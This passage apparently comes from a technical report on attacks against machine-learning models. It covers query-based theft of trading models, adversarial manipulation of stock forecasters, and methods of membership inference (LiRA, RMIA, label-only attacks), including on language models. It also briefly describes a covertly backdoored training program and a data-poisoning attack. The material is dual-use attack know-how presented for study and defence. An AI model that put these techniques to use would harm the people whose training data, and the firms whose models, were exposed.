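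| Queries allowed per day | Time needed | Edge left if it halves every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 days | 0.07% | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 8 days | 45% | 83% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 91% | 98% | over 99% |

The result depends heavily on the half-life, and 30 days is only an assumption. Nehemya and colleagues' models predicted the direction of the next price move correctly roughly two-thirds of the time, and were about as accurate in the six weeks after training as on the training data. Other models may lose accuracy much faster.

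If the edge starts at $10,000 a day, the copy could earn about $1,800 on its first day and about $78,000 over the rest of its life. At BigML's 2016 rates, the queries would have cost between 74 cents and $37, so the thief loses far more money to the delay than to the fees.

The thief would make those profits only if nobody else traded on the signal, but the owner is probably still using it. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a share will rise by $1, and every 1,000 shares bought raise the price that buyers pay by 10 cents. A single trader does best by buying 5,000 shares, at a profit of 50 cents each, or $2,500. If two traders know about the rise and each buys the amount that is best given the other's purchase, they buy about 3,333 shares each and make $1,111 each. Each earns 44% of what a single trader would, and together they earn less than the single trader did. If the thief's $78,000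 shrank in the same proportion, it would be about $35,000.

Errors in the copy reduce its value further. For a model that predicts only "up" or "down", let a be the target's accuracy and F the copy's fidelity. If the disagreements are random, the copy's accuracy exceeds one half by (2F − 1)(a − ½). A target that is right 53% of the time has an advantage of 3 percentage points over guessing, and a copy with 90% fidelity keeps 2.4 of them. The loss can matter because even profitable price models are typically only a few points better than simple baselines, according to Goldblum and colleagues. Trading costs could use up the copy's remaining advantage.

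A thief who can query the model can already trade on its answers, so the copy is worth only the fees it saves and the extra forecasts it provides beyond the daily limit. If the owner retrains the model, the copy goes out of date and the thief has to start again, while the subscription keeps its value.

### Manipulating the model's owner

An attacker can also use a copy to look for small changes in market data that would make the owner's model forecast a rise, and so make the owner buy.

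Nehemya and colleagues tested an attack on three neural networks that predicted whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. Their attacker controls the victim's data feed, perhaps by intercepting it or by being a dishonest broker. Because prices change too quickly to work out a new manipulation each minute, the researchers used 120 past samples to compute one pattern of changes that would push the forecast upwards whatever the current prices were. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the price, or two cents on a $100 share.

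When the attacker knew the network, the network forecast a rise in more than 92% of manipulated cases on average. The baseline is roughly 50%, because half of the test cases were real rises. Random changes of the same size barely affected how often the network forecast a rise. For IBM and Apple shares, patterns computed on one network also worked on the others in 93% to 95% of cases, probably because all three networks used the same preprocessing. The effect generally weakened over the six weeks of testing and was weakest in a week when the market fell sharply.

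Retraining a network on manipulated examples as a defence cut the attack's success from more than 90% to around 70%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy on unmanipulated data from almost 70% to just under 60%. Nehemya and colleagues also suggest comparing data from several brokers, which is simpler but means paying for each feed.

The attacker in Goldblum and colleagues' study places orders that change the order book, and so doesn't need to control the feed. They computed patterns of orders on two simpler models and tested them in simulation on an LSTM that predicted Ford's share price ten seconds ahead. Of the forecasts that had been correct and differed from the one the attacker wanted, one pattern switched 31% to the attacker's choice and the other switched 40%. The added orders made up less than 1% of the book.

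The effect on a real trader is less certain. Even before any attack, the models were right only 34% to 37% of the time when choosing between "up", "down" and "little change". The simulation added orders to historical data, so other traders couldn't react to them. Some of the patterns also resembled spoofing (placing orders to fake supply or demand), which has been illegal in the United States since 2010.

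The two groups disagree about which shares are vulnerable. Goldblum and colleagues could hardly affect forecasts for Nvidia. Its share price was then high and its trading volume was about a fifth of Ford's, so each added share was a large change. Nehemya and colleagues argue that the method works only on shares with low volume, since a busy order book may change completely before the attacker's orders arrive. If both are right, the method may work on only a few shares.

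Both groups trained their stand-in models on market data rather than stealing a model, and the stand-ins were similar enough to the target models for the attacks to transfer. A copy made through queries might work better against a model with unusual features, but these experiments suggest that a manipulator may not need a copy.

### What insiders can take

Former employees don't need to infer a strategy from its outputs. In April 2024, the trading firm Jane Street sued the rival firm Millennium Management and two traders, Douglas Schadewald and Daniel Spottiswood, who had moved there that February. Jane Street accused them of stealing a secret strategy for trading Indian options. According to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street and Millennium settle dispute over alleged trading strategy theft*, the strategy reportedly made $1 billion in 2023.

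The traders said they had relied on experience and expertise, not on secret algorithms or automated signals. BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Avoids Disclosing Secrets to Millennium in Dispute* also reports that the judge refused to bar them from using the strategy. The two sides settled in December 2024 on undisclosed terms. According to Claims Journal (2024), the settlement left open whether the law protects a trading strategy as a trade secret.

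The two sides also disagreed about how much the strategy was worth to another firm. Jane Street claimed that the traders had cost it more than $150 million in profits between February and March. Schadewald put the pair's earnings for Millennium at about $4 million by mid-April, according to Bloomberg News' *Ex-Jane Street Trader Pillories Claims He Stole Trade Secrets* (2024). The claimed loss is almost 40 times those earnings, whereas the owner in the crowding example above loses $1.25 for every dollar the second trader makes. A rival could do that much damage if its trading pushed prices against the owner on every deal, but both figures come from parties to a lawsuit.

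Jane Street's lawsuit and the publicity around it drew the attention of India's markets regulator, which barred the firm from the country's securities market in 2025, as Risk.net reported in *Sebi unravels Jane Street’s ‘sinister’ trades*.

Nothing described here shows that anyone has stolen a trading model through queries. The experiments used researchers' own models, and Jane Street's allegations concerned people who had worked with the strategy.

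### Queries and trade-secret law

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. The Defend Trade Secrets Act prohibits acquiring one by "improper means", such as theft, bribery, misrepresentation or espionage. The Act's definition of improper means expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. A customer who worked out a model's weights from its answers could argue that this was reverse engineering.

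*Compulife v. Newman* suggests how a court might respond. Compulife's public website calculates life-insurance quotes from a private database of rates. Competitors used a program to send it more than 800,000 requests in four days, and the trial court found that they took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes. In August 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a judgment of about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages.

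Anyone could get a quote from the site, and there was no limit on how many. The court held that the whole collection could still be a secret although each quote was public, and that a method could be improper without being otherwise illegal. In an earlier ruling in the same case, it had said that collecting quotes by hand was unlikely ever to be improper, but that it might well be improper to use a bot to collect more than any person could. In its 2024 opinion, the court added that automated collection can be legitimate, but stressed that these defendants had copied the order of Compulife's code to make their requests work. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2024), Rutstein, one of the defendants, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that an action lawful for a person shouldn't become unlawful when a robot performs it.

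It isn't clear that the ruling would cover model extraction. The competitors collected the quotes they wanted, whereas someone copying a model collects forecasts and has to work out the parameters from them, which looks more like reverse engineering. The number of requests may also matter. A person could type the four queries for the invented forecaster in a minute or two, and could even manage 100 a day for 74 days. According to Rutstein, Compulife's site didn't ask visitors to accept any terms. A paid forecasting service normally would, and a customer who broke them might face a claim for breach of contract whatever a court decided about trade secrets.

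Someone who only watches orders on a public exchange would seem to have a stronger defence, because the trader has to show the orders to the market. But public visibility may not be enough. The Eleventh Circuit compared the scraping of Compulife's site to an older case about secret aerial photography, in which taking a trade secret was improper even though it was visible from above.

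## How do a model's answers reveal that a record was in its training data?

Training adjusts a model until its answers on the training data are close to the correct ones. The model therefore tends to do better on those records than on similar records it wasn't trained on, and membership inference exploits the difference. The attacker, who has the record and its correct answer, tries to judge whether the model does better on it than it would if the record were new to it.

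For a classifier, the usual measure is again the loss, here −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. A spam message the filter scores at 0.98 has a loss of 0.02, and one it scores at 0.60 has a loss of 0.51. Training lowers the average loss on members. Some of the improvement carries over to new records, because the model has learned general patterns such as the link between "prize" and spam. A model is overfitted if it does much better on its training data than on new data.

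### One threshold for every record

*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) describes a membership test that takes one query. The attacker computes the model's loss on the record and compares it with the model's average loss on its training data, which developers often publish. If the record's loss is lower, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

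They measured success by membership advantage, which is the share of members the attacker identifies (the true-positive rate) minus the share of non-members the attacker wrongly calls members (the false-positive rate). Guessing gives an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack gives 1.

An even simpler test checks only whether the model classifies the record correctly. Suppose a spam filter correctly classifies 99% of its training emails and 96% of new ones. An attacker who calls every correctly classified email a member identifies 99% of members but also wrongly labels 96% of non-members as members. The test's advantage, here 3 percentage points, is always the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data.

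Yeom and colleagues tried the loss threshold on image classifiers, in tests where half of the records were members. It caught more than 99% of members. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 87% of the records it flagged were members. That figure fell to 69% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and to 50.5% on handwritten digits, where guessing would give 50%.

Overfitting makes membership inference possible, but a model can also leak membership without overfitting. Yeom and colleagues wrote a malicious training program that uses a secret key to add disguised examples for each record. Anyone with the key can construct a record's disguised versions, query the model with them and check for the expected answers. Models trained this way were almost as accurate as normal ones on ordinary inputs. The attack requires the supplier of the training software to cooperate, so it is little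 evidence of how much honestly trained models leak.

### Learning the difference from shadow models

An attacker who doesn't know where to set the threshold can learn it from models whose training data they know. Shokri and colleagues introduced this method.

1. The attacker collects data that resemble the target's training data and draws several training sets from them.
2. The attacker trains a shadow model on each set, in the same way as the target or on the same cloud service.
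3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and marks each answer "in" or "out".
4. The attacker trains a classifier, called the attack model, to predict "in" or "out" from a shadow model's answer and the record's correct label.
5. The attacker queries the target with the record in question and gives its answer to the attack model.

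The experiments used between 10 and 100 shadow models for most data sets. The attacker has to query the target only once for each record being tested, unless there is no suitable data for training the shadow models. If there is none, the attacker can generate it by starting with random records and repeatedly changing a few features, keeping the changes that make the target more confident, because records that the target classifies confidently probably resemble its training data. On a data set of shopping histories, this took 156 queries per synthetic record, or about 4.7 million for the 30,000 records that Shokri and colleagues generated. At Google's minimum price in 2016, those queries would have cost about $2,300.

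| Data for the shadow models | Accusations that were correct | Members identified |
|---|---|---|
| Real shopping records | 93.5% | 99% |
| Each feature drawn separately from published statistics | 79.5% | 99% |
| Records synthesised by querying the target | 89.6% | 53% |

The target model in these tests sorted shoppers into 100 classes. When it sorted them into two, only 50.5% of the records that the attack identified as training data actually were. With two classes, one probability determines the other, so the attack model has only one useful number, as it would with a spam filter. The two-class model was also less overfitted, which would have weakened the attack.

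### How reliable is an accusation?

All the success rates above come from tests in which half of the candidates were members. In practice, members may be much rarer. If an attacker tests emails from random users, perhaps one in a thousand was in the filter's training data. The share of accusations that are correct, called precision, is

precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F),

where T is the true-positive rate, F is the false-positive rate, and π is the share of candidates who are members. Suppose that an attack has a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and that the attacker uses it on a million candidates.

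| | Half are members | One in 1,000 is a member |
|---|---|---|
| Members among the candidates | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Members identified | 5,000 | 10 |
| Non-members wrongly accused | 500 | 999 |
| Accusations that are correct | 91% | 1% |

The attack is the same in both columns, but a positive result is good evidence of membership in one and almost worthless in the other. If one candidate in a thousand is a member, an attack that identifies 1% of members can wrongly flag only about one non-member in a million if 91% of its positive results are to be correct.

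In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argue that researchers should report an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Many earlier papers reported balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers when half of the candidates are members. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks that both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses about everyone else, so it is a danger to those users. The other is right about any given user 50.05% of the time, which is too close to chance to endanger anyone.

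Another common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. Like balanced accuracy, the AUC can hide an attack that is very accurate on a few people, because the AUC averages over all false-positive rates, including ones too high to be useful.

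### Records that are easy for every model

The loss threshold does badly by the stricter standard. Carlini and colleagues applied it to a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 92% of new images, and the attack's balanced accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, only 48% were members. None of the 1% with the highest loss were members, so the test was good at ruling records out but could not confidently identify members.

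A low loss is poor evidence of membership because some records are easy to classify. Almost any filter will recognise a message that promises a lottery prize in exchange for bank details, whether or not the message was in its training data. A genuine email from a lottery company to its staff is harder. A filter might give it a 0.6 probability of being legitimate if trained without it, and 0.9 if trained with it. A single loss threshold strict enough to exclude the scam message when it was not in the training data would also exclude the staff email when it was.

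Training on a record also changes the model's answer more for some records than for others. Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's losses in the models trained on it with its losses in the rest. For some images the two sets of losses overlapped almost completely, while for others they were far apart. So the attacker needs to know what loss is normal for the particular record.

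### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' method, the likelihood-ratio attack or LiRA, compares two hypotheses about the target model f: that its training data included the record, and that they didn't. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, states that for a given false-positive rate, the test that identifies the most members is one that puts a threshold on the likelihood ratio,

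Λ = p(f | trained with the record) / p(f | trained without it).

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for a whole neural network, so LiRA replaces the network with a single number, the network's confidence p in the record's correct label. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without it, and collects each one's p.

The attacker next describes each group with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Confidences fit one badly because they can't exceed 1 and tend to cluster just below it, so the attacker first converts each confidence p into its logit, t = ln(p/(1 − p)). This is the same transformation that turned a logistic filter's scores into linear equations. Logits have no upper or lower limit, and in the experiments they were roughly normal.

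The attacker then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logits in each group, queries the target for its own logit t, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

Λ = N(t; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(t; μ_out, σ_out²),

where N(t; μ, σ²) = e^(−(t − μ)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

The curves also let the attacker estimate how often rare values occur. An attacker who only counted shadow models could not measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% with 256 of them, because each model is 0.4% of the total.

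Suppose the logits for an email have a mean of 4 in shadow filters trained with it and 2 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target filter gives the correct label a confidence of 0.98, which is a logit of ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89. At that logit, the normal curve for filters trained with the email has a height of 0.397 and the curve for the others has a height of 0.067, so the likelihood ratio is about 5.9.

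This is moderate evidence that the email was in the training data. It raises a prior probability of 50% to about 86%, but one of 0.1% to only about 0.6%. About 2.9% of filters trained without the email would be at least as confident as the target filter. To get a false-positive rate of 0.1% on this email, the attacker would have to require a confidence above 0.994, which only about 14% of filters trained with the email would reach.

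If the shadow filters' logits for the lottery scam average 4.2 when they are trained on it and 4.0 when they are not, the likelihood ratio at the same confidence of 0.98 is 0.96. The target's answer then gives almost no evidence about whether the message was in its training data.

### What the likelihood-ratio attack achieves

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on the same image classifiers, using 256 shadow models for the attacks that needed them.

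| Attack | Members identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | Same, CIFAR-100 | Balanced accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues' loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack model | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% |

LiRA's balanced accuracy is only about 4 percentage points higher than the other attacks', but it identifies many more members at a low false-positive rate. Even at that rate, if one candidate in a thousand were a member, only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 records it flagged as members would be members.

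Carlini and colleagues also added the parts of the attack one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Giving each image its own threshold, halfway between its average loss in models trained on it and its average loss in models not trained on it, raised the share of members identified from zero to 1.7%. Using logits raised it to 1.9%, and fitting normal curves raised it to 5.6%. The remaining gains came from querying the target with altered copies of each image. Developers often train image models on mirrored and slightly shifted copies, so the target may fit those unusually well too. Two queries per image raised the share to 7.5%, 18 raised it to 8.4%, and 162 gave no further improvement.

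The slowest part of the attack is training the shadow models. At six minutes each, 256 of them would take one machine about 26 hours. The attacker can arrange the training sets so that each record in a collection is in half of them, and then use the same models to test the whole collection. But testing a record added later requires training new models.

An offline version of LiRA avoids this by using only models trained without the record, which the attacker trains in advance. The attacker then estimates how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member, which is the 2.9% above in the email example. On CIFAR-10, the offline version identified 7.1% of members, compared with 8.4% for the full, or online, version.

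### Getting by with fewer models

LiRA needs many shadow models because it estimates a separate mean and spread for each record. Carlini and colleagues found that with fewer than 64 shadow models, it is better to assume the same spread for all records. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces a different approach, RMIA, which compares the record with many others drawn from the same population.

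For a record x and a comparison record z, they ask how much more likely training would be to produce the target model θ if x had been in the training data than if z had been there instead. By Bayes' rule, this is

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x | θ) / Pr(x)] / [Pr(z | θ) / Pr(z)].

Here Pr(x | θ) is the target's confidence in x's correct label, and Pr(x) is the average confidence of the shadow models, which the paper calls reference models. Suppose the target gives an email 0.98 and the reference models average 0.93, a ratio of 1.05. For an ordinary comparison email, the figures might be 0.96 and 0.95, a lower ratio of 1.01.

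The membership score is the share of comparisons that x wins. If it beats 970 of 1,000 other emails, it scores 0.97. In the simplest version, the attacker can choose the expected false-positive rate by setting a minimum score for calling a record a member. A minimum of 0.999 gives an expected rate of 0.1%. A stricter version requires x to win by some margin. The offline version uses only reference models trained without x and scales up their average confidence to make up for the lack of models trained with x.

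Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured the share of members identified on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

| Reference models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, online | RMIA, offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | not possible | 1.19% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.76% | 1.71% |
| 4 | 0.97% | 1.38% | 2.91% |
| 127 offline, 254 online | 1.37% | 3.39% | 4.18% |

RMIA's advantage is clearest when the attacker can train only a few models. With 254 models, online RMIA and online LiRA performed similarly overall, and LiRA had a slightly higher AUC on CIFAR-100. The offline LiRA results may understate how well that attack works, because Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran its published code and got much weaker results than Carlini and colleagues had reported, though they say other researchers had the same experience.

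RMIA requires less training but more queries, because the attacker must also query the target on the comparison records. With 250 comparison records, it identified about as many members at low false-positive rates as with 25,000, although its AUC kept improving up to about 2,500. The attacker can reuse the target's answers on these records for every record tested.

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2023) describes another method, which needs no shadow models. The attacker queries the target with records known to be outside its training data, then trains one model to predict, from a record's features, a confidence that the target would rarely exceed if the record were a non-member. This gives each record its own threshold, and the attacker doesn't need to know the target's architecture. However, in Zarifzadeh and colleagues' tests,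 RMIA with a single reference model did better, and tuning the threshold model meant training several versions of it.

*Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026) shows that LiRA and RMIA are both likelihood-ratio tests from a single family. They differ in what they assume about the distribution of scores and in how much they estimate separately for each record. The paper also proposes BaVarIA, an addition to LiRA that combines each record's estimated spread with a prior assumption, so that a few unusual shadow models have less effect. With enough shadow models, BaVarIA gives the same results as online LiRA. LiRA remains the main benchmark for new attacks, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026).

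### Membership from labels alone

If a filter returns only "spam" or "not spam", the attacker has no confidence score to compare, but can still measure how much an email has to change before the label flips. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) uses this measurement in place of the confidence score.

In a logistic model, confidence and distance from the decision boundary are equivalent measurements. An input x lies at a distance of |w·x + β| / ‖w‖ from the boundary, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector and w·x + β is the logit of the model's confidence. So an email with a logit of 4 is twice as far from the boundary as one with a logit of 2. The relationship is only approximate in neural networks because their boundaries are curved. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) also found that members tend to lie further from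 the boundary than non-members.

An attacker can estimate the distance in several ways. One is to start from a random input with a different label and move along the boundary towards the record until the gap stops shrinking. A simpler way is to make random changes to the record, such as adding or removing a few words in an email, and count how often the label stays the same. If 970 of 1,000 altered copies keep their label, the email is probably far from the boundary. The attacker uses a shadow model to decide how many copies must keep their label before calling the email a member. For images, a few rotated or shifted copies also provide some evidence, with far fewer queries.

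On images, the boundary-distance attack did at least as well as an attack that used confidence scores. On other kinds of data, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used random changes and 10,000 queries to come within 4 percentage points of the score-based attack's accuracy. Most of the models they tested were heavily overfitted and had small training sets, and the tests measured overall accuracy.

Later work found weaknesses in label-only attacks. *OSLO* (2024), which proposes a one-shot version, reports that existing attacks typically need many queries and struggle to identify many members at low false-positive rates. Xu (2023), in *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance*, found that the estimated distance to the decision boundary depends heavily on the random starting point, so an attacker may get opposite answers for the same record on different runs. The usual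 search missed the nearest part of the boundary for more than half of the records tested. Xu's version first measures the distance towards every other class, then continues with the shortest, but a two-class spam filter has only one other class to try.

### When the output is a forecast

For a regression model, the attacker compares the forecast with what actually happened. The error is ε = y − f(x), where y is the true value, and errors are usually smaller on members. Yeom and colleagues assume that errors are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviation σ_S on training data and σ_D on new data. The record is more likely to be a member if its error is smaller than

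σ_D √(2 ln r / (r² − 1)), where r = σ_D / σ_S.

Suppose a return forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point on the days in its training data and 2 points on other days. The ratio r is then 2, and the attacker labels a day as a member if the error is below a threshold of 1.36 points. This would correctly identify 83% of members but wrongly label 50% of non-members as members, for an advantage of about 32 percentage points. If errors on new days were only 10% larger than on training days, the advantage would be about 5 points.

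Under these assumptions, the test can never identify a member with confidence. Even a perfect forecast is only r times as likely for a member as for a non-member, because a model sometimes predicts a new day correctly by luck. If r = 2, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify only about 0.2% of members.

Yeom and colleagues tested the method on linear and decision-tree models of gene activity, film ratings and doses of the drug warfarin. The results matched the formula when the attacker knew both standard deviations. An attacker who knew only σ_S and used it as the threshold did better than the formula predicted, because more training errors were close to zero than in a normal distribution.

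The idea behind LiRA should help here too. An attacker could train shadow forecasters with and without a particular day and compare their errors on that day. This could matter most for unusual days, such as a crash, which a model is unlikely to forecast well unless it was trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks on Deep Regression Models for Neuroimaging* (2021) used trained attack models against neural networks that perform regression on brain scans, but the attack models also used the networks' gradients and internal activations, which a black-box attacker can't see.

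The attacker must also be able to submit the old record. With a stock predictor that accepts a list of features, the attacker can do this for any past day whose features they can reconstruct, but not if the service accepts only a ticker symbol and forecasts tomorrow's return.

### Queries and shadow models needed

The table gives the numbers used in the main experiments. Most of them could vary, and using more shadow models generally makes an attack more accurate.

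| Method | Output needed | Queries to the target | Shadow models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label correct? | Label | 1 | None |
| Loss or forecast-error threshold | Score or forecast | 1 | None, if the attacker knows the usual training loss or error |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack model | Scores | 1, plus about 156 per synthetic record if the attacker has no data | 10 to 100; 8 with synthetic data |
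| LiRA | Score | 1 to 18 | 256; fewer than 64 weakens it considerably |
| RMIA | Score | 1, plus 250 to 2,500 reusable comparison queries | 1 to 4 for a cheap attack, up to 254 for the strongest |
| Quantile regression | Score | 1, plus reusable queries on known non-members | None, but at least one threshold model |
| Label-only, with random changes | Label | 10,000 | At least 1, to set the threshold |

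Copying a small neural network took thousands of queries, but most score-based membership tests need only a few per record. The attacker trains the shadow models on their own computer or cloud account, where the target model's owner cannot see them. With LiRA, the owner may see only a customer asking about a single email.

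## When does membership inference work, and what does it prove?

Membership inference works well when training on a record clearly changes the model's answer to it. Attacks on large language models usually do little better than guessing, because each passage is one of millions and the model typically trains on it only once. But in tests on a model that forecasts brain signals, the best attacks identified every person whose recordings were in the training data. Even a successful attack may be weak evidence in a dispute, because an outsider usually can't show how often the test would give a positive result for a model that had not trained on the record.

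### What makes a record easier to detect

Each extra pass over the training data makes a model fit those records more closely. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025) trained more than 4,000 language models on web text and attacked them with LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack. For a model with 140 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 57.3% after one pass over the data and 79.7% after ten, compared with 50% for guessing.

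Repeating training data can make membership inference easier even when the total amount of training stays the same. The attack had an AUC of 62.0% against a smaller model trained once on a whole data set, and 74.4% against one trained twice on half of it. At very low false-positive rates, however, the attack sometimes identified fewer members after later passes over the data than after earlier ones.

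Duplicates within the data have a similar effect. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on Pythia, a family of language models trained on a known collection of text called the Pile. The attacks were less successful on models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates.

A small training set gives each record more influence, but the model also has to train long enough to fit the records. Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for one pass on between 50,000 and 10 million passages. The AUC peaked at 75.3% with about a million passages and was below 70% at both extremes. With 50,000 passages, one pass had probably taught the model too little for members to stand out. With the training set fixed at 8.3 million passages, larger models leaked more.

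Unusual records are also easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues compared the 1,000 passages LiRA was most likely to identify in one model with the 1,000 it was least likely to. The easiest passages tended to be longer and contain more distinctive words. Passages used late in training were also easier to identify. Ordinary text is harder to detect because much of it appears elsewhere. In Duan and colleagues' data, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the average Wikipedia non-member also occurred in the training data.

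An attacker who can add training data may be able to find out whether an ordinary record was in the training set, using an attack called poisoning. Suppose a spam filter is a decision tree, and each leaf returns the share of its training emails that were legitimate. A patient's email to her doctor falls in a leaf with 99 other legitimate emails, so the leaf returns 100% whether or not her email was in the training data. An attacker with a copy of the email sends it to four test accounts and reports it as spam each time. If the retrained tree puts identical emails in a leaf of their own, that leaf returns 20% if the patient's email was in the training data and 0% if it wasn't, so one query is enough to tell. The attack works only if the filter learns from user reports, the owner does not remove duplicates, and the attacker reports the copies before the owner retrains the filter.

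### What an average can hide

Like the AUC, the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate can hide the complete exposure of a few people. Suppose a filter was trained on 100,000 emails, and an attack always identifies 50 unusual ones but can only guess about the others. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identifies those 50 and about 100 more by luck, or 0.15% of members, compared with 0.1% for pure guessing. The AUC would be 50.03%. The owner could not tell from either figure that 50 emails are completely exposed. To find them, the owner would have to test individual emails on many filters, some trained with each email and some without it, as Carlini and colleagues did with images.

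An attack can do better on average without being certain about anyone. Half of the candidates in Hayes and colleagues' tests were members, yet of the 1,000 passages that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not. The results also varied between training runs. Changing the order of the data could turn a correct identification into a wrong one, so an attack's success on one model is an unreliable guide to who would be exposed in the next.

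### Heartbeats, brain signals and electricity use

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models*, Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues (2024) attacked models that forecast medical signals. Their attacker already has some of the training data and uses it to train an attack model. One set of attacks used only the average squared error of each forecast. Others compared the trend or the repeating cycles in the forecast with those in the real signal, since a model might reproduce the rhythm of a heartbeat from its training data especially well.

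The table gives the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate, for forecasts five readings ahead. ECGs record heart activity, and EEGs record brain activity.

| Forecaster | Parameters | ECG, squared error only | ECG, best attack | EEG, squared error only | EEG, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 800 | 1% | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| LSTM | 34,000 | 2% | 4% | 18% | 44% |
| TimesNet | 160,000 | 3% | 36% | 2% | 8% |
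| PatchTST | 3 million | 34% | 99% | 7% | 63% |

The largest model leaked the most, but size was not the only factor, since the LSTM leaked far more than TimesNet on EEG data. The members and non-members also came from different patients, and the EEG data covered only 32 patients. An attack model could therefore have learned to recognise patients' signals without detecting anything about the forecaster. That can't fully explain the leakage, because recognising patients would work about equally well against any forecaster.

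Johansson, Olsson and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting*, ran Koren and colleagues' type of attack on two forecasters, an LSTM and a newer model called N-HiTS. The attack identified at most 0.03% of records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is stricter than the 1% Koren and colleagues used. Johansson and colleagues also stopped training early to limit overfitting.

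Other attacks did much better. Johansson and colleagues adapted LiRA and RMIA to forecasts and also trained a neural network to tell members from non-members. They used EEG recordings and the hourly electricity use of Portuguese households. They trained each forecaster on data from 20 people or households, cut into overlapping windows of 100 readings followed by the 20 readings to forecast. They tested attacks on single windows and, in what they call user-level inference, on all the data from one person or household.

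The online attacks use shadow models trained on data from some of the people being tested, while the offline attacks use only other people's data. The table gives the best result from any attack, measured at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for single windows and zero for users.

| Data and forecaster | Windows, online | Users, online | Windows, offline | Users, offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 100% | 2.4% | 42% |
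| EEG, LSTM | 3.8% | 41% | 2.1% | 19% |
| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% | 0.9% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 38% | 1.3% | 9% |

The user-level attacks combine weak evidence from many windows by multiplying their scores. If each window makes membership 1.01 times as likely, 1,000 independent windows make it about 21,000 times as likely. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring windows contain almost the same readings. Even so, the attacks on EEG data often worked well with only a small share of a person's windows.

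The figures for users are somewhat uncertain because each run included only 20 non-members. A test that wrongly flags 5% of non-members on average would flag none of the 20 in about 36% of runs. The forecasters also fitted their training data better than new data, despite early stopping. On EEG data, N-HiTS's average error relative to the size of the signal was 60% larger for new people than for people in its training data. Training on more people made the attacks less successful, while longer forecasts made single windows easier to identify.

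### Emails, transactions and share prices

Johansson and colleagues list financial transactions among the data that researchers still need to test. The closest tabular results described so far come from Shokri and colleagues' tests on shopping histories, but their target model did not forecast anything, so the results are only a rough guide to a credit or trading model. Like the people in the EEG tests, each bank customer can contribute hundreds of records that show recognisable habits, so user-level tests would be more informative than tests on single payments.

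An attacker learns only what membership in the training data implies. Someone who tests an email already has its text, perhaps because they sent it. If the filter's owner trained it only on customers' mail, a positive result suggests that the email passed through a customer's account. An attacker with several emails from the same person could combine the results. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey, describes an attack by Song and Shmatikov that needs very few queries to detect whether a model was trained on a particular user's texts.

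Membership in a credit model's training data could reveal that someone had borrowed from a particular lender, or had defaulted if the lender trained the model only on defaulters. A trading model trained on a broker's client orders could reveal who the clients were. Finding a public share price in the training data would reveal hardly anything private, since the price isn't tied to any client.

### Recognising the date instead of the record

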